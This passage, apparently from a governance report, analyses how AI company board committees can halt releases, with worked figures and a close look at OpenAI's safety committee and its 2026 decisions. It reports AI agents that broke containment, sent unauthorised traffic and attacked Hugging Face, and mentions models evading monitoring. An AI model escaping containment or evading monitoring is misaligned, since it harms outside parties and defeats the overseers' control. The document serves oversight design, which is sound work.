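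When a committee has never used its veto, it is hard to tell whether it never needed to or did not dare to. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A committee can test its power with an unannounced drill. The secretary sends a realistic finding on a Friday afternoon and records how long it takes for enough directors to meet and reach the person who can halt the release.

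With an automatic hold, directors do not have to find the courage to stop a launch when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. They agree on the rule when no launch is near, much as stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. A hold also requires the people who want to launch to prove their case, as it would have done before the Challenger launch.

Automatic holds can still fail if the committee lifts each one within the hour because management asks it to, or if staff learn to describe results so that they fall just short of the trigger. A committee should worry if no hold lasts beyond the first meeting about it, if results cluster just below a threshold, or if the number of reports drops soon after the company introduces the rule.

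### What hospitals found

Nobody has run an experiment on company boards, but hospitals have tested similar choices on doctors. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared two warnings against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with certain painkillers. Some of the 1,963 clinicians saw an ordinary warning, and others saw one they had to answer. Requiring an answer made no difference. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the ordinary warnings and 25% of those that required an answer.

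A related trial used a warning that came close to blocking prescriptions of warfarin with an antibiotic. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these warnings, against 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients, though unharmed, had waited too long for a drug they needed.

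The near-block worked much better than the compulsory answer, but it also delayed treatment. The comparison is rough because the trials involved different drugs. Doctors also see many warnings a day and can dismiss one with a click, whereas a board committee might see twenty findings a year and would have to write down its reasons. A required response should therefore work better on a board than on a busy ward, but only if directors can't satisfy it with a token reply.

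Another hospital system reduced the harm a block could do by making it easy to lift. Doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that the number of duplicates fell and that doctors called about only 3% of the blocked orders, apparently because they didn't think most of the tests were worth a call.

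### When management knows more than the directors

A veto and an automatic hold both give directors the final decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why that power may be worth little. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a manager recommends a project to a superior who can overrule him. The superior learns enough to judge the project herself with probability *E*, and the manager does so with probability *e*. She makes her own choice if she is informed, but if only the manager is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, she approves whatever he recommends.

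If the directors properly investigate one launch in five and the chief executive always knows the facts, the chief executive effectively decides the other four, although the board could lawfully have reversed each decision. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors approve more without checking when they have too many decisions to make or too little time for each. Part-time directors face both problems a week before a launch.

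In the model, closer checking leads a manager to put less work into his proposals, because he expects his superior to overrule him. He may also withhold information from her. He gains by informing her when their aims are close, because she will probably choose something he likes, but when their aims are far apart he does better to keep her uninformed and get his own way.

The model assumes that the manager's favourite project is always worth something to the superior, so she approves it even when uninformed. This assumption fits AI badly. Suppose a launch has a 99% chance of earning $100 million and a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. On average it loses about $101 million, so directors who know only these odds should refuse until they learn more. If the possible damage were only $2 billion, the launch would gain about $79 million on average, and approving it without learning more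 would be reasonable. An automatic hold therefore makes most sense when the possible damage is so large that directors should wait for more information.

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who likes advice but dislikes being overruled. If he tells the board more, he gets better advice, but the directors are also better able to overrule him. A more independent board uses the information more aggressively, so beyond a certain degree of independence he tells it nothing. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board.

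In simplified form, he shares what he knows if

*A* + *p* × (*m* − *b*) ≥ 0

where *A* is the value to him of better advice, *p* is how much sharing raises the chance that the board takes over, *m* is what he gains if a board that takes over is well informed, and *b* is the value he puts on staying in control. With made-up values of 1 for *A*, 1 for *m* and 6 for *b*, he talks only if sharing raises the chance of losing control by no more than 20 percentage points. An automatic hold, which makes that loss certain for some findings, could easily push him past the limit.

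The model assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for information. That was once true of most companies, but it is less true of an AI developer where testers can write to the safety committee and outside assessors send it unredacted reports. In the 2005 draft of their paper, Adams and Ferreira expected friendliness to matter less as directors gained other sources, and warned that making a board more independent would not be enough without also improving its access to information. They also considered separating the directors who advise from those who monitor. The chief executive then speaks freely to the advisers but may still tell the monitors nothing, so a separate safety committee needs good sources of its own.

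Those sources are imperfect too. Assessors see only what the company lets them see. A tester may also hesitate to report a result if her message will automatically stop a launch her team has worked on for months, even if she would have mentioned the same result freely in a briefing. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) recommends that ethics boards combine and cross-check several sources, since reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative.

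Another argument against strong powers applies when directors know something that management does not, for example from an assessor's confidential report. *Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit, 2019) models a superior with private information who urges a manager to choose a smaller project. If the superior can also cut the project back herself, the manager proposes one larger than he wants, expecting her to trim it. She then has more reason to exaggerate the bad news, and he has more reason to disbelieve her. Levit concludes that she may be more persuasive without the power to intervene.

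At an AI company, a chief executive who wants a million users at launch might propose three million and let the committee bargain him down. But this problem arises because he can't verify what the committee tells him. If it can show him a log of forty attempts and four failures, he doesn't have to take its word. Levit's warning applies more strongly when the evidence is only an assessor's hunch.

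### An illustrative year of findings

These arguments suggest that a hold makes directors act more often but makes other people report less. Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect. No company has published these figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose a company's staff and assessors make 20 findings a year that might justify stopping something. Five are real problems and 15 are false alarms, but nobody can tell them apart at first. Under briefings, people report 90% of the findings and the company acts on 40% of those. Under automatic holds, people report only 60%, but the company acts on 95% of those.

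- **Real problems stopped.** Briefings stop 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8 a year, and holds stop 5 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 2.85.
- **False alarms acted on.** Briefings cause 15 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 5.4 needless delays, and holds cause 15 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 8.55.

Holds therefore stop 1.05 more real problems a year but cause 3.15 more needless delays. They are worth using if missing a real problem does more than three times as much harm as a needless delay. A failed biological-weapons safeguard easily meets that condition, but a chatbot that is sometimes rude may not.

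Holds also stop more real problems than briefings as long as people report more than about 38% of findings (0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.95), which is less than half the reporting rate under briefings.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Real problems stopped (briefing / hold) | False alarms acted on (briefing / hold) | The hold pays if a missed problem costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 / 2.85 | 5.4 / 8.55 | More than 3 delays |
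| Reporting under holds drops to 30% | 1.8 / 1.43 | 5.4 / 4.28 | Less than 3 delays |
| Assessors raise reporting under holds to 80% | 1.8 / 3.8 | 5.4 / 11.4 | More than 3 delays |
| The company acts on 70% of briefings | 3.15 / 2.85 | 9.45 / 8.55 | Less than 3 delays |
| There are 45 false alarms instead of 15 | 1.8 / 2.85 | 16.2 / 25.65 | More than 9 delays |
| Under briefings, the company acts on 60% of real problems and 20% of false alarms | 2.7 / 2.85 | 2.7 / 8.55 | More than 39 delays |

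The last row matters most. The original example assumes that the company is as likely to act on a false alarm as on a real problem. If directors and managers can tell the difference even moderately well, a briefing stops almost as many real problems as a hold and wastes far less time. The case for automatic holds is therefore strongest when directors and managers judge warnings poorly, either because the science is immature or because they want to launch.

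A required response might provide most of the benefit of a hold. If people reported 85% of findings under a required-response rule, the company would have to act on about 67% of those to stop as many real problems as a hold does. The coroners' record suggests that this rate is optimistic unless recipients face consequences for ignoring findings.

In the example, all delays count equally, but a company can shorten them. If the committee usually clears a false alarm in two days instead of two weeks, each needless delay does about six-sevenths less harm, assuming harm is proportional to time. A company that wants to use holds should probably work harder at clearing them quickly than at making them rarer.

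### Four objections to automatic holds

**People will game the trigger, and they will try harder when more depends on it.** A manager has little reason to dispute whether a result counts as a failure if it only goes into a briefing, but he has a strong reason if it stops his launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules only move discretion into defining, measuring and checking the trigger. They want an independent supervisor to keep the raw logs and timestamps, audit a sample of decisions, and publish any change to the counting rules. A committee could ask its auditors or assessors to do the same, which would make gaming the trigger riskier.

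The objection that directors don't understand the technology well enough for an automatic hold is partly right. A committee that can't follow a test result will probably lift the hold when management asks, so it will have formal authority without real control over the decision, as Aghion and Tirole describe. But directors who don't understand a finding are no better at deciding whether to use a veto, and a veto lets the launch proceed while they decide. It would be sensible to give the committee a technical adviser and to require the tester's own view before any vote to resume. If the directors still can't follow the evidence, a second expert could review it while the launch waits.

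**Competitors won't stop.** Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer. This is a strong objection to a year-long pause but a weak one to a four-day hold. In the worked example, holds add about three needless four-day delays a year, which is less than two weeks in total. What competitors do also doesn't affect whether this company's safeguard works. Competitors' behaviour matters more for dangers that every developer is creating at once, and directors may reasonably consider it when they vote to resume. They should put the argument in the written reasons, because otherwise "our competitors are ahead" can be used to justify lifting every hold.

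**A hold can delay a safety fix.** Patients in the hospital trial faced a similar delay. Suppose a company holds a new model because its safeguard failed in 4 of 40 attempts, but the old model, which millions of people are using, fails in 12 of 40. If the new model is otherwise no more dangerous, the hold makes the public less safe. The rule should let a named safety officer release a change that only tightens safeguards, and require the officer to tell the committee within 24 hours. The committee should also see how the held model compares with the one it would replace. Management will sometimes describe an ordinary product update as a safety fix, so an assessor or auditor should check these exceptions afterwards.

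### Mixed designs

A company does not have to choose one degree for everything, and it can combine them for a single finding.

**A hold that expires** stops the launch when the finding is made and lets it resume after five working days unless the committee votes to extend the hold. A hold over a false alarm then ends without a vote if nobody thinks the alarm matters. Management could stall until the hold expires, so the five days should begin only when the committee has the tester's record and any data it has asked for. Directors may also fail to meet. If one hold in ten lapsed through neglect, the number of real problems stopped in the worked example would fall from 2.85 to about 2.6, still well above the 1.8 under briefings. But one lapse in ten is too many for a danger that could kill thousands of people, and in that case the hold should last until the committee lifts it.

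Under **a permission that expires**, work stops on a fixed date unless somebody renews the permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents, meaning models that carry out standing instructions on their own. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. This catches dangers that never produce a finding, because somebody has to review the arrangement even if nothing has gone wrong.

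With **a required response backed by a hold**, the committee has five days to answer a warning, and the launch stops only if it doesn't. The hold causes little disruption because directors who answer on time never trigger it, and it prevents the launch from going ahead by default if they don't answer. The company must still make sure that the deadline falls before the launch.

The committee can also let one person lift a hold. It names a director with technical knowledge who can end the hold by telephone. She records her reasons the same day, and the full committee reviews them within a week. This arrangement suits findings that are usually false alarms. If she lifts nearly all the holds, the committee should either narrow the trigger or question her judgment.

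Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor's concern should go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the highest level, someone outside the chief executive's control could stop a short list of actions. A company could set up the lower steps itself, for example by briefing the committee when a weakness first appears, requiring a response if it is still there a month later, and imposing a hold after that.

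A company could give its safety committee a veto that the full board can override. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes a contract that would let a company's directors overrule an outside ethics board with the same voting majority that board had reached. Under such a rule, if four of a safety committee's five members voted to stop a launch, at least four-fifths of the full board would have to vote to restart it. This protects the company from an eccentric committee, but adds little if the same few people sit on both bodies.

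### Which findings suit which degree

The choice depends partly on how hard the harm would be to undo, how often this kind of finding is a false alarm, and whether the decision needs a judgment that nobody could write down in advance. If the harm is irreversible, the company should lean towards an automatic hold. If false alarms are common or the decision needs judgment, a briefing or a required response is usually better.

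| Finding | Suggested degree | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model sometimes gives rude or useless answers | Briefing, in a regular summary | Engineers can repair it after launch |
| A known weakness has not improved for two reports running | Required response | Directors need to decide whether to tolerate it |
| A safety lead objects in writing to a release | Required response before the release, backed by a hold | The objection may rest on judgment, and nobody should launch before directors answer |
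| An assessor cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Required response, backed by a hold | The evidence is ambiguous, but such cases are rare |
| A planned release is within the rules but makes directors uneasy | Veto | No trigger could describe it in advance |
| A biological-weapons safeguard fails before release | Automatic hold, with no expiry | The harm could be enormous |
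| Testers find a dangerous ability in a model whose weights the company plans to publish | Automatic hold, with no expiry | The company cannot take published weights back |
| A model in internal use enters an outside system or evades monitoring | Automatic hold on its access | Harm may already be spreading |

Directors should keep a general veto whatever else they choose, because every list of triggers omits something.

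The activity a company halts should depend on the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one safety framework under which the company restricts a model's deployment if it can't achieve the necessary deployment safeguards, but pauses further development if it can't achieve the necessary security. Cancelling the public launch would not help much if thieves could copy the model from the company's computers.

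Matching the action to the danger matters most for models that a company uses internally before release. These models may have privileged access to the company's systems and do important work there, yet, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains, governments and the public generally can't see how companies use them. A rule that holds the launch doesn't restrict this internal use, which may continue for months before any launch.

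Such a rule can miss warning signs that nobody yet understands, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A briefing in May would probably have described it as a minor network fault. An automatic hold, triggered by any unexplained contact with an outside system, would have cut off the agents' network access before anyone understood the traffic. The engineers would then have had to explain the traffic before restoring access.

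An automatic hold should be narrow. By late 2026 AI writes most of the leading developers' code, and some models help to monitor others, so switching off a widely used internal model could stop much of a company's work and perhaps disable one of its safeguards. Removing one model's network access or returning it to a closed test environment is a smaller step that staff can take within minutes. The committee would learn of the hold within 24 hours and decide when to lift it.

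When nothing has gone wrong, an approval that expires suits internal use better than a hold. The committee could approve a new model for use inside the company for 60 days and list the systems it may enter. Before the committee renewed the approval, the head of safety would report what the model had done, which incidents remained unexplained, and whether anyone had given it more access than the committee approved. If the report was late, the model would lose access to the most sensitive systems first, and staff could keep using it for routine work.

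## OpenAI: a board committee that can halt a release

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details at the time. In May 2024 Helen Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, told the *TED AI Show* podcast that directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

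Much of the directors' evidence came from two executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a memo of about fifty pages for the independent directors, using material largely from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

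The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their legal discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner's account does not necessarily contradict this, because directors who can't rely on what they hear about safety have a serious problem even if no product is dangerous.

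The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive. But they had no staff of their own and few sources of information besides the executives, so they could not quietly establish the facts or make a case that employees would accept. A power to stop releases would not have helped with ChatGPT either because, according to Toner, nobody told the board about the release beforehand.

### From giving advice to delaying releases

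In May 2024 the board created the Safety and Security Committee. Four directors, including Altman, led it, and its other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness, according to OpenAI (2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so it had no power over releases. Altman was also the executive responsible for those releases.

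The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, and the board adopted its recommendations in September. One was to make the committee independent of management. Altman and the employees left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his board seat.

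The new committee gained the briefings and the power to delay releases described earlier. OpenAI also promised it reports on how models behave after release and regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives directors a source of information other than the executives who want to launch. However, according to the announcement, the committee would exercise the power to delay "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee's four directors could stop a release by themselves.

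OpenAI also announced in September 2024 that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 does not include this approval step. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The committee may have approved the document anyway, but the written procedure lets the people who must follow the release rules decide what those rules are.

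### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's restructuring gave two state attorneys general a say in these arrangements. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. In December 2024 the company proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan.

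The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, negotiated for stronger terms. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan under which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details the conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

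Under both sets of conditions, the Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. For example, testers might conclude that a model falls just short of the level at which the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against biological weapons, while an outside expert tells the committee that the tests were too easy. Under the framework, the chief executive could release the model as it is, but the committee could insist on the safeguards first. These powers settle the doubt from 2024 about whether the committee needs the full board to act, and directors can use them without proving that anyone broke a rule.

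The California agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Read literally, this is stronger than a veto, because OpenAI could not release a model if the committee did nothing. But the agreement adds that the right should be "consistent with current practice", and the practice OpenAI had described was a briefing followed by a possible delay. OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording, because outsiders cannot tell what counts as a safety action or what the committee must approve.

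A second condition is that, on safety and security matters, the corporation's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. If an executive warns that a two-week delay will cost $200 million, a director can answer that the figure is irrelevant.

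The rule has gaps. It excludes the profit motive but does not always favour caution, because a director could sincerely believe that releasing a useful model quickly benefits humanity. The agreement applies the rule to directors but not to executives. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, but he makes release decisions under the *Preparedness Framework* as chief executive. The rule also covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

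The agreements also require two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. One must chair the committee, but the other does not have to join it. The chair may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, and must receive everything the corporation's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety. This would have addressed part of the problem of 2023, though the chair gets only what management chooses to tell the corporation's board.

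Finally, the attorneys general secured some continuing oversight for themselves. Under the California agreement:

- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, such as a change of control, a new mission for the corporation, or a reduction in the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense.
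- The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, though the agreement does not specify how many days.
- Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives must be available every quarter.

These terms do more to protect the structure than to ensure that anyone learns about a dangerous model. OpenAI does not have to notify the attorney general when a safeguard fails or when the committee delays a release, and the agreement does not require members of the safety committee to attend the meetings. An official could learn a great deal by asking questions every quarter, but would have to know what to ask.

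The agreements do improve on ordinary company law in one respect. A shareholder who sues over poor oversight must overcome the obstacles described earlier and show harm to the company. The attorneys general can act on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that they could therefore intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to halt a dangerous release, though nobody has tested this in court.

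### How a release decision works

The *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could contribute to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger of this kind, while one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table applies the degrees of force introduced earlier to each step.

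| Step in the framework | Degree of force | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Testers report a model's capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group | Mandatory escalation, but to an internal group and not to directors | The group reviews the report |
| The group recommends what to do | Briefing | Leadership may decide without the group |
| A model reaches "High" capability | A hold that the chief executive can lift | The release waits for sufficient safeguards |
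| The chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk | Management's decision | The release goes ahead if the answer is yes |
| The committee learns of the decision | Briefing, with a right to demand reports | The release goes ahead |
| The committee or the board intervenes | Veto | The release goes ahead if they do nothing |
| A model reaches "Critical" capability | A hold on development that management can lift | Development stops until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |

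Two of these steps stop work by default, but neither is a fully automatic hold, because management decides when the work may resume. The framework also has no required response, because the committee never has to answer a finding in writing or by a date. The advisory group's reasoning does go on record, and OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model. If the contract with the committee does require the committee's approval, the veto in the table becomes a hold, and the procedure is much stronger than the published version.

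This procedure applies only to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover, including some systems that OpenAI uses only internally. The advisory group decides doubtful cases. If it wrongly decides that the framework does not apply, nobody prepares the reports that would later show the mistake.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and the lack of safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. The decision follows the usual procedure. A committee that reviewed it would have to apply the mission-only rule, so members could consider whether the public would be less safe but not whether OpenAI was losing customers.

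### What changed in 2026

When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. California's SB 53, however, requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which is the newer one. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework omits the promise to stop developing a model at the "Critical" level. It does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, so California could probably penalise the company more easily for an unsafe release than for continuing to train a model it had promised to stop developing.

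OpenAI soon had to act on that promise. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, as this report recommended earlier for cases of doubt, and the episode suggests that a developer can work with such a trigger.

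Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified any for that level when it published the framework, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. By August, it had not made that update. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security requirements while many other tasks remained paused.

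Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether requirements the company wrote during the emergency count as specified safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that they were improvised. OpenAI could reply that nobody can design good protections for a model years before it exists. But a company is under little restraint when it writes the standard and also judges whether it has met it. The committee could have provided some restraint by approving the standard before work resumed.

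On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI still cited its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, although it had promised to consider an update at least once a year. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI had concluded the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

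One new practice resembles an automatic hold. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, as it should have before the Challenger launch. In the announcement, OpenAI does not specify who may restart the work or whether directors are told about the alert. It would be sensible to also notify the committee within 24 hours and require its approval before staff restart anything after a confirmed violation.

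### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data before a "final review" had also delayed a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back.

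This testimony weakens the criticism that the committee's powers go unused. Directors have exercised the veto twice, so it is clearly more than a formality. The informal delays may matter even more, because they suggest that a release waits while the committee gets its answers. The right to ask questions would then work like a short hold. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests this, though it doesn't establish that the company needs a vote to proceed.

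But the testimony leaves out most of what is needed to judge how well the committee works. OpenAI has not made public which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what concerns. Two delays in five releases would suggest a more assertive committee than two in fifty. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's performance in a case against the company.

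The committee could publish a short annual table without revealing anything useful to attackers or competitors. For each intervention, the table could list the broad type of danger, the length of the delay and whether the company changed the model or its safeguards. Readers could then see whether the delays made a difference.

### What directors knew about Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did not involve a release, so a committee that concentrated on launches might have missed it. OpenAI's staff made several decisions in the preceding weeks that directors could have reviewed. Not For Private Gain reconstructs them from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts:

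1. On May 12, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to exchange messages. A team noticed in May but did not understand the significance.
2. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
3. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
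4. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems. Only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, and it announced this on July 21.

It is not public when the committee first heard about any of this, or whether management had told it about earlier failures to contain models. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that only establishes its role after the attack.

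The *Preparedness Framework* did not oblige anyone to tell directors sooner. The incident trigger suggested earlier, if it had a 24-hour deadline and covered unexplained activity in a test, would have given the committee notice by June 28, nine days before the tests resumed. A briefing might still have changed nothing, since the specialists had already decided they did not need to stop. A required response would have made the directors ask why, and an automatic hold would have kept the tests stopped after July 4 until the committee voted to resume them.

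Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It is easier to accept that the attack was avoidable than that it was foreseeable, because the June 27 warning stands out more in hindsight than it did at the time. But OpenAI did not need to foresee an attack to stop a test whose behaviour it could not explain.

### Who paused the training

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also suspended its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to Not For Private Gain, the large run restarted on August 28.

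In its announcement, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we" and does not mention the board or the committee. The simplest explanation is that management decided and informed the directors, because the framework gives such decisions to management. The committee could also have asked for the pause privately and preferred that management take the credit.

Whoever decided on it, the pause is good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work when it is alarmed. We can infer little from it about the committee, because an oversight body matters most when management does not want to stop. Here, an embarrassing public incident had already given executives strong reasons of their own to act. OpenAI could clarify who decided with one sentence in its next announcement.

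### Overlapping boards

The foundation filled the second nonprofit-only seat by appointing Paul Christiano on September 9, three weeks after the pause was announced and about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for the appointment. He attends meetings of the corporation's board as a nonvoting observer, according to Stokel-Walker. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the timing was partly due to the outcry over Hugging Face.

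Nine of the foundation's eleven directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the corporation's board. The foundation's strongest power over the corporation is to replace its directors, and a majority of the foundation's board is six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano agreed that the corporation's board had failed, they would need four more votes from people who sit on that board.

The foundation's board created the safety committee and could presumably narrow its authority, although the attorney general would receive notice first. Of the four members named in 2024, only Kolter did not sit on the corporation's board after the restructuring. The committee is independent of management, but the other three members also owed duties to the business.

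Business ties add to the concern. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which works with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The *Report Card* also lists D'Angelo as a shareholder in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone made a bad safety decision, but Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in this position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

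The foundation's own finances may also give it a reason to favour speed. It owns about a quarter of the corporation and will receive more shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises this concern about the nonprofit, including its safety committee. The mission-only rule forbids members from acting on that financial incentive, but nobody can easily check what influenced a vote.

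OpenAI has answered these concerns mostly with the terms it accepted in 2025. The committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board, and now a second director doesn't either. Anyone who serves on both boards must take annual training on the difference between their duties. A majority of the corporation's directors must be independent, though the corporation's board decides who qualifies.

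Overlap is also useful because directors who sit on the corporation's board learn about its plans and problems first-hand. A completely separate nonprofit board would be freer to object but might depend even more on briefings. A reasonable compromise for the safety committee would be a majority of nonprofit-only members and one or two who also sit on the corporation's board, which would require more appointments like Christiano's.

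### A part-time committee without known staff

The committee's lack of resources may be a bigger weakness than its membership. Its members are part-time. Suppose OpenAI makes 20 significant releases a year, and a careful member needs two days per release to read the reports and question the testers. That is 40 working days a year, not counting time spent on incidents, training runs or models used internally. Members with other jobs would have to rely on summaries for much of this, which would give the people who write them considerable influence over the committee's decisions.

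Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the corporation, although it had hired people to give away money. As of September 2026, the foundation had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked about safety research staff, Taylor said the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

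The committee needs a small office of people to read test logs and follow up on unanswered questions. Taylor had a point about research, since it would be wasteful for the foundation to build a second set of laboratories, but this work doesn't require a laboratory. His description also fits badly with an agreement that lets the nonprofit halt the corporation's releases.

The foundation has the means to fix this. The corporation must give it the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could ask for three or four technical staff who report only to its chair. Employees on loan from the corporation would know its systems but might hesitate to embarrass their future managers, so the foundation should hire at least some of the staff itself. It could pay them from its own funds,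 since its stake in the corporation is worth close to $200 billion.

The committee gets other useful help from its regular contact with the safety teams and, from November 2026, from the reports of embedded assessors, but somebody has to review and compare the information. The committee also has more work than it did in 2024, including overseeing the Hugging Face investigation and considering the letter from the safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

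A stock market listing would make clear terms more urgent. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Under the current structure, other shareholders can remove up to a third of the corporation's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and the committee's contract will both survive the listing. Investors have reason to ask too, because a committee they do not elect can keep the company's products off the market.

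## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. At Anthropic, by contrast, trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors, but the company's published rules rarely require those directors to approve anything before a launch.

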